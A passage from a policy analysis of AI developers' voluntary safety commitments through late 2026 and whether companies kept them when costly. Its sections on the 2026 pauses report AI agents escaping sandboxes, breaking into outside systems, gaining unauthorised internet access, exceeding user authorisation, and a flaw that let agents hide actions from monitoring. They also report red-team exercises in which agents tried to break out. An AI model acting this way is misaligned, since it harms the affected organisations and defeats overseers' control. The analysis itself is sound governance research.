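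Each company in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that point, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the most demanding of the joint promises, because keeping it could mean giving up the company's next product. But each company sets its own limit, and could make the promise much easier to keep by setting a high one.

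The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused much less on safety. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Olson complained that its closing statement was mostly about economic opportunity, whereas the Bletchley and Seoul meetings had secured specific commitments from large AI companies to test their systems with government safety institutes. The United States refused to sign even that statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Several developers signed a European Union code of practice later in 2025, but the code was a way to comply with an existing law, the AI Act. The leading developers made no new joint commitment on the scale of Seoul until September 2026.

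### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the proposal and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it without making a pledge, posting "Dario is right".

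Admitting evaluators is the only one of the three steps that a company can take alone without giving up too much. It loses some privacy but doesn't fall behind its competitors. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, and Amodei was asking for coordination on this point. Altman's quick response shows that one company's promise can prompt a close rival to make one too, at least when the promise requires fairly little sacrifice.

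Foreign governments wanted more than pledges. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, endorsed a statement calling for mandatory testing before a model's release. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also wanted countries to explore a United Nations institution that could set and verify standards. The American government did not endorse the statement, but eight days later it had a voluntary agreement of its own.

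### The four parts of the Joint Commitment

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. As quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it requires each company to do four things:

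1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
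4. Put an independent committee of the board of directors in charge of overseeing all this and receiving the teams' and auditors' reports.

The auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, not whether they are strict enough, so a company that chose lax controls and followed them faithfully could pass. The company also chooses its auditor, which the Cato Institute counts as an advantage because it avoids government licensing. Under the four parts, the auditor reports to the company's own board, and nobody has to publish the findings.

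The Joint Commitment has stronger requirements for checking than the Seoul commitments, but weaker ones for acting on what the checks find. It requires an outside auditor, but a company that finds a serious danger only has to make sure that somebody remedies it. Its four parts don't define an intolerable risk or oblige anyone to hold back a model. They also leave out Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was "a start".

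The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX attending as xAI's owner, and the White House announced deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

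The White House published these deadlines before any of them had passed, so the first evidence of whether companies meet them is due at the end of December. The companies agreed on a date for hiring an auditor, which suggests that at least some hadn't hired one in the two months since they signed. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for minimum standards to audit against.

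Sources differ somewhat on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding, citing the news outlet Semafor, but adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one. The White House's wording on the board review commits the companies only to trying.

### Paris and Dumfries House

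Six weeks after the White House signing, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed it: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. This list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) names the same ten. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) mentions seven participating companies, which is probably the number whose executives joined the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that executives of seven did, in person or by video.

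France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as a signatory too, but Japan, whose prime minister took part in the meeting, isn't on the Canadian list. The American treasury secretary also took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

The developers promised to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, and build ways to interrupt a running model. All the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in one public repository, and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. The governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

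The repository could do more about the free-rider problem than anything in the Joint Commitment, because it would help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones. But the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, noted that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

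The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts international discussions, ran confidential talks afterwards, and the principles appeared on 4 December. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and says it is unclear whether the ten principles bind anyone. Under one principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), developers and the organisations that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". That could become important if a court or legislature defined the proportion. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are meant to build trust in AI, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

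### Four possible motives

Companies might make promises like these to earn trust, to forestall law, to bind their rivals, or because they believe the technology is dangerous. Their own explanations don't show which motives they had. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg posted that the Joint Commitment "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended, but an executive with any of the four motives might have said so. However, each motive would lead to differences in when companies make promises, what they promise and who joins.

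| Motive | Timing | Content | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning trust | After scandals, or as public opinion worsens | Visible measures on whatever worries people | Companies that need goodwill, together or alone |
| Forestalling law | When a law looks likely, and rarely at other times | A cheaper version of the proposed law | Everyone the law would cover |
| Binding rivals | When the race is close | Shared limits, with ways to catch and punish cheats | The closest competitors, including foreign ones |
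| Belief in the danger | When new evidence alarms insiders, whatever the politics | Expensive limits on the worst risks | Those who are worried, even if nobody else joins |

Several motives could operate at once, and one company may sign out of fear while another signs to please the president.

### How promises can head off a law

Economists have worked out the second motive in most detail, mainly by studying pollution. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model an industry and the consumers who want it to be cleaner. The consumers can get a law passed, but informing themselves, organising and lobbying takes time and money. The companies act first, and if they clean up a little voluntarily, a law would add less benefit for consumers and may no longer be worth campaigning for.

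A simplified version shows how much the companies have to offer. Let *R* be the benefit that a law would bring the campaigners, *v* the benefit they already get from the companies' voluntary measures, *K* the cost of a campaign and *π* its chance of success. The law would add only *R* − *v*, so they campaign if

*π* × (*R* − *v*) > *K*

The companies can stop the campaign by offering *v* = *R* − *K*/*π*, which is always less than the law would have required. Suppose the law is worth 10 to the campaigners and a campaign costs 2. If the campaign is sure to succeed, the companies have to offer 8. If it has a 50% chance, 6 is enough. If it has a 20% chance or less, they don't need to offer anything.

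Maxwell and colleagues show that a voluntary measure that heads off a law can, in some conditions, leave both companies and the public better off, because neither has to pay for a political fight. They also found that an increased threat of regulation, which they measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies in American states to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. Membership is an imperfect measure of that threat, because people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on companies directly, by complaining to the local factory or buying from somebody else.

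Applying the model to AI raises two difficulties. First, companies in the model clean up before campaigners decide what to do, but AI developers have mostly made promises and left delivery for later. Those promises can prevent a law only if people believe them. Second, companies that promise nothing can free-ride, because they also benefit if no law passes. A government can help reduce free-riding by inviting every leading company to sign commitments on the same day, when a refusal would be conspicuous.

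In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether modest promises reduce the demand for law. They ran experiments to measure how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, even the activists and officials, who might be expected to see through a weak promise. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

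The experiments were about familiar environmental problems, where people may have had a reasonable idea of what a voluntary measure would achieve. People know much less about what an AI auditor can find. That could make them easier to reassure or more suspicious, and the experiments don't show which.

### Timing

Companies stopped making large joint promises between the Seoul commitments and September 2026, which fits well with the idea that the threat of law prompts such promises. They made their first ones while the Biden administration was pushing for federal oversight. In October 2023 it issued an order that required them to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another, aimed at curbing state regulation. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* calls this order a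 significant win for several major developers. Companies had less to fear from American law during this period.

A desire to earn trust explains the gap less well. Quinnipiac's polls showed Americans growing more pessimistic about AI in the year to March 2026, so a company mainly interested in public opinion had good reason to act. Models also became more capable, which gave companies worried about the danger more reason to act too, but they could have responded by tightening their own safety policies without a joint announcement.

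The timing of developers' promises in September 2026 doesn't show which of the four motives led to them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, foreign leaders were demanding mandatory tests, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Each motive would have given developers a reason to make promises then.

The events of spring 2026 are more revealing, because the companies were bargaining over a specific rule. In April Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws, which alarmed officials. The administration began drafting an order on pre-release review of new models, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days. The companies pushed for 14, according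 to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

The order Trump signed on 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which the framework cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the order. The companies accepted a voluntary version of a rule they feared and negotiated to make it less burdensome, much as the pre-emption model predicts. They may not be the only reason it was weakened, since Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he worried about competition with China. Cooperating also gave the companies little protection from government restrictions. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

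### Content

The Joint Commitment covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that behave in unintended ways. Officials worry about these things, but many voters were angrier about electricity bills, water and jobs, which the commitment doesn't mention. Companies have addressed some of those complaints separately. Global News reports that after protests against data centres, Canada's AI minister announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies to limit noise and pollution from new sites and work with communities on electricity and water. A promise meant to win over the public would look more like that agreement than the Joint Commitment.

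The promises resemble proposed laws, which suggests that developers made them to pre-empt regulation. The Cato Institute observes that some proposals in Congress also require internal safety measures and independent verification, and it thinks the public promises could calm some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation. But the text the developers signed allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company determined to avoid any law would probably have tried to keep that sentence out, though a law codifying the four steps would still be mild.

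Some of the content is hard to explain unless developers really fear the technology. The 2023 list included testing whether models could copy themselves, which few customers were asking about. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the Dumfries House Principles mention "potential existential risks", and mentioning human extinction is unlikely to reassure customers. But if fear were the main motive, the promises should have become more demanding as models became more dangerous. The promise to hold back a model whose risks are intolerable dates from 2024, and the Joint Commitment of 2026 contains nothing as demanding.

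These texts show little sign that companies have managed to bind their rivals. Amodei's call to coordinate the pace of development would have bound them, but the Joint Commitment left it out. The companies don't inspect each other, as nuclear plants do through INPO, and they lose nothing if a competitor reports them. Han and colleagues' model depended on promises that took effect only when the other side made them too, and on a penalty for breaking them. The AI developers' promises have neither feature. Antitrust law may partly explain this, so the weak terms don't prove that the companies didn't want to restrain one another.

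### Signatories

All five main American developers signed the Joint Commitment, as one would expect whether they wanted to head off a law that would cover them all or to bind their rivals. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, but no Chinese developer signed the Joint Commitment or the Paris Call. The absence of Chinese companies would be a serious flaw in an agreement meant to bind rivals, but their signatures are hardly necessary to head off an American law.

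The Paris Call divided the same American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed, while Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. The signatories may have held different beliefs from the absent companies, or the absent companies may have disliked the text's request for a clear regulatory framework and clearer liability. Companies also had less to gain from Washington by signing, since the American government hadn't signed. After July's break-in, Hugging Face had an obvious reason to want better warnings about incidents.

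Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators is the best evidence that belief in AI's dangers motivates such promises, because the company made it alone and before it knew what others would do. Anthropic could also have been protecting its image as the careful developer, especially with a share sale coming. If openness to evaluators began to lose it customers or investors, whether it kept the pledge would help show which explanation is right.

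### Companies that ask for law

Some developers keep asking for regulation, which is strange if they make promises to avoid it. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman said AI safety shouldn't be left to technology companies, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both published further ideas for regulation around the start of December, as a new Democratic-controlled Congress prepared to take office.

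Developers may be asking for a mild law to avoid a harsh one. They have complained for years about differing state rules, and a single federal law could override the strictest of them. The pre-emption model would then still apply, with a weak law serving the same purpose as a voluntary promise. But companies would also ask for a law if they feared the technology, or if they wanted their rivals to slow down along with them. Their positions on specific provisions are better evidence of their motives than their general support for legislation. A company that accepts a regulator with power to block its own models is giving up much more than one that asks for common testing standards.

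If the Joint Commitment was meant to reduce demand for new laws, it had little visible success in its first two months. Although it had the broad membership that worked best in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, most of the governors elected in November supported tighter rules on data centres. This is a poor test, because those rules were mostly about matters the Joint Commitment doesn't cover. But demand for laws on model safety continued too. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for immediate legislation and a separate AI regulator. Support for regulation might have been higher without the companies' promises, but nobody seems to have surveyed the same people before and after the signing.

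## Whether developers kept their promises when it was costly

Premise 4 is that developers will keep their safety commitments even if that delays a product or lets a rival get ahead. Their record since 2023 gives this premise limited support. The leading companies have kept most of their less demanding promises, but that doesn't show they would keep more demanding ones. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before it had to act on it, but OpenAI twice stopped training its best models in 2026, for a few weeks at most.

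### Scores for the cheaper promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published. Two of the researchers answered every question separately for each company, agreed about 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements in discussion with their co-authors.

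The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This helps the argument that shared interests sustain self-governance, because the Forum's members train most of the models people worry about. But some of the others scored badly partly because they hardly develop models, so the promises didn't suit them.

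Companies scored highest on the promise to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, with an average of 92%. Half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that generate pictures or sound. The eight that did still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other promise.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They also report that none of the other five companies got full marks, and if that is right, only the lower figure is possible.

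Neglecting the promise to protect model weights would be odd, since their theft would be a disaster for the company. Many companies may have protected their weights well but said little about it, because describing the defences could help an attacker. A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly.

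In other ways the scoring was generous. Companies got credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promises had changed companies' behavior, since many companies might have tested their models and offered rewards for finding bugs anyway.

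All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. Companies seem to have kept promises more reliably when doing so also helped their business. But none of the 30 questions was about giving up a product or a lead over competitors, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence for premise 4.

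The Seoul promises are a harder test, because keeping them could mean holding a model back. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that by early 2026 twelve companies had published the kind of safety framework the promises call for.

The Future of Life Institute grades such frameworks, among other things, in its AI Safety Index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes the Summer 2026 edition, for which seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute still listed this edition as current in early December. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got an A in any area. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, lists a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F for xAI and Mistral.

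The grades are partly a matter of judgement, and the institute has a point of view, having published the 2023 call for a pause. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, didn't answer its survey, so some of the low marks may reflect missing answers. Mistral said the institute's approach didn't fit how Mistral develops models.

The Index's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned the internal "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development, a finding that bears directly on the Seoul promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as calling this "moving the goalposts". Only a company that has set a serious limit can weaken it, and these four also had the four highest grades, so the retreat doesn't make them less careful than xAI or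 Mistral.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat is the easiest to follow, because it publishes successive versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a record of the changes. The first version, published in September 2023, was also the first such framework from any company. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic level, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against theft of the model and against people seeking its help to make biological and similar weapons.

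Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated this more directly: if a new model was too capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

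Anthropic kept a costly promise by adopting ASL-3 when its own rules called for it. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had estimated in its policy that ASL-3 security would need roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related work. It later called the cost reasonable.

But Anthropic also tended to relax its rules around the time they began to constrain it. The company publishes a log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it admitted some small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. In the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the standard didn't have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. There were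 sensible arguments for both changes, since testing every three months had left less time for thorough tests and few employees were in a position to steal a model.

A third change came in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior researcher. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy required it to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the threshold. The change saved it little work at the time, because it had already published a report on similar risks for its newest model.

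The rewrite also dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could speed up AI research so much that two years of progress would take one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own highly capable models are at least as safe.

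| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is well ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close rivals are careful | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic is as safe as they are |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses an exception to lower the required safeguards | No promise to delay |

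Anthropic still promises to delay in the two situations where waiting would hurt it least. A company that is well ahead can pause without losing its lead, and a company whose rivals are all careful has less reason to fear that one of them will overtake it by skipping precautions. Premise 4 is about a close race with a careless rival, where Anthropic no longer promises to delay.

The old pledge had always had an exception. In the 2023 version, Williams and Freund found one for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2025 version contained a much broader one. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. This extended the exception from emergencies to ordinary competition,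 and in 2026 it became part of the main policy.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is a version of the free-rider problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, reported by Firstpost, that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

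In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also described some practical difficulties. Its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The political climate had turned against regulation. The highest levels of security might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic quotes a RAND report's judgment that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", so a pledge to pause until such protection exists could mean pausing indefinitely.

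Williams and Freund report a further justification for changing the policy. Under the old one, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The criticism is fair, but it also implies that a strict promise may lead a company to fool itself or the public. If so, a developer's own tests are least reliable when a lot depends on them.

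In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his own name, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. One commenter on the post blamed Anthropic for that impression, saying they had heard from its employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

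Karnofsky seems to be right about what the pledge said, and the critics seem to be right about the impression it gave. The impression matters more for an argument based on trust, because few customers or officials read footnotes. Anthropic got some credit for a firm pledge while keeping the right to change it.

Williams and Freund were at first fairly negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards and promised to report regularly on its models' risks. But they worry about losing a clear test. Releasing an inadequately protected model would have obviously breached the old pledge, causing a public outcry and perhaps prompting regulators to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic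 could publish a report admitting that the risk is unacceptably high, explain why it is going ahead anyway, and probably face a much weaker reaction.

A precise promise makes it easier for outsiders to tell when a company has misbehaved. Anthropic made its promise less precise, which reduced what it would lose by going ahead.

Later versions soften the change a little without reversing it. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In a July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover. This may well be sincere, but nobody outside the company could show that it had failed to consider a pause.

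Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. Four companies, including Anthropic, had weakened their red lines by July. This is consistent with that fear, but the Index doesn't show that the other three followed Anthropic's example. They may have responded independently to the same competition.

The rewrite is strong evidence against premise 4 because Anthropic had staked more of its reputation on safety than its rivals had, and it still concluded that it couldn't promise to bear the cost of a long pause alone. But a company may be more cautious in practice than its policy requires.

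### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI paused the training of Astra, its next flagship model, in August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. By then the pause had lasted more than two weeks, and OpenAI was also holding back its largest training run until new safety rules were in place.

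The immediate trigger for OpenAI's pause in frontier model training was July's break-in at Hugging Face, but Sam Altman said that no single event had been decisive. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, he also cited models improving faster than researchers had expected and several observations of varying degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with the developers' intentions. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. The company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it hadn't used them in that test because it had underestimated the system.

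OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise. Its safety framework committed it to having safeguards in place during development, not just before release, for any model that reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it thought Astra might have done so. Some of its new measures went further than the framework required. This is a better example of a developer keeping a costly promise than anything in the White House study.

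The public already knew about the break-in when OpenAI stopped. Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had carried on as normal, so protecting its reputation is a plausible motive. But it also had an uncontrolled system, and would have wanted to fix that even if nobody else had known.

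The pause probably delayed OpenAI by a few weeks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August, and the company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. During the pause, OpenAI moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to safety work. 杨 suggests that the pause could slow the company against its competitors and affect its share sale. It could help or hurt the sale, since investors might prefer a short delay to another break-in.

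Anthropic's pause drew less attention. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. This pause also became public after the failure that probably led to it. It covered only part of the company's training, so it presumably cost less than OpenAI's.

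### The September pause and the shelved release

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, which its developers had meant to prevent. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Associated Press instead attributed the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents had probed US government websites.

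OpenAI used the time to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Some moved from one system to another, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while evading its monitoring. It repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

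This pause seems to have begun before the public knew about the configuration error, and OpenAI announced it within about a week. The pause is therefore somewhat better evidence for premise 4 than the August pause. But officials and journalists had been watching OpenAI closely since July, and it might have expected the incident to become public.

OpenAI didn't disclose that it had resumed training until three weeks later, on 23 October. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several further weaknesses in its internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards,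 but they hadn't verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's most expensive decision may have been to shelve a finished or nearly finished product. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorised. The public couldn't have known about those results, so exposure of this particular problem didn't force the decision.

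It is unclear how much holding back the model will cost OpenAI. The company had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship model to offer. A model that exceeds its instructions can also do expensive damage to customers, who would have good reason to complain or sue. OpenAI will lose some sales and perhaps some ground to rivals if it releases a repaired version a few months later, and much more if it abandons the model for good.

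Anthropic had made a similar choice in April, before that summer's break-ins, when it offered Mythos Preview only to a handful of trusted organisations. It gave up wider sales of its most powerful model until it launched successors in June. But holding the model back also brought publicity and helped Anthropic's image as the careful developer, so the net cost may have been small. Its dispute with the Pentagon clearly cost it military business, and it didn't give way.

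| Decision | Trigger | Length | Likely cost | Did the public already know of the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | About two months, until it launched successors | Wider sales of its best model | No |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Hugging Face break-in and signs of misalignment | More than two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | A few weeks' delay to Astra | Yes |
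| Anthropic pauses riskier training, August | Probably break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks | Delay to part of its training | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | A short delay | Apparently not, but the company was under scrutiny |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | No announced end | A product planned for October | No |

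### Short pauses and open-ended ones

Developers can plainly bear some cost for safety, and not only after a scandal. The known pauses in training were short, though, and a simple calculation shows why short pauses are easier to justify. Suppose that each day of delay costs a company *c*, that fixing a problem takes *d* days, and that going ahead without the fix brings a probability *q* of a loss *L*. Pausing is then worthwhile if

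*c* × *d* < *q* × *L*

In a hypothetical case where each day of delay costs a company $100 million and it faces a 10% chance of losing $20 billion, the company should be willing to pause for up to 20 days. An 11-day pause is well within that limit, but a six-month pause would cost about $18 billion and make sense only if the loss were at least 90% likely.

OpenAI's problems in August and September were faults that engineers could find and repair in a few weeks. Anthropic's old pledge could have required a pause with no known end, because nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards. A company could reasonably accept a short pause and refuse an indefinite one, so OpenAI's pauses are consistent with Anthropic's rewriting of its pledge. Refusing long pauses is a problem for self-governance because the most dangerous models are likely to need the longest ones.

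The calculation, like Han and colleagues' model of the AI race, leaves out harm to the public, so a developer could make the right choice for its shareholders and still stop too late to protect the public.

It is also hard to tell how much of this restraint came from concern for trust. An AI agent that escapes its test environment could damage its developer's own systems or provoke a lawsuit. Governments were threatening stricter rules, and some employees were deeply worried about where the technology was heading. Any of these could have led to a pause. Isolating the effect of trust would require a case in which a developer faced a serious loss of public confidence but little danger to its own operations, and none of the pauses was such a case.

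Most of the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have disclosed more about their failures than most other developers. A less open company might have delayed several models for safety reasons and called it a routine schedule change. Another might have found something alarming, cut its tests short because a competitor was about to launch, and told nobody. Companies have more reason to publicise restraint than corner-cutting, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are, but outsiders cannot tell by how much while those decisions stay private.

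## Whether a developer can gain trust without becoming safer

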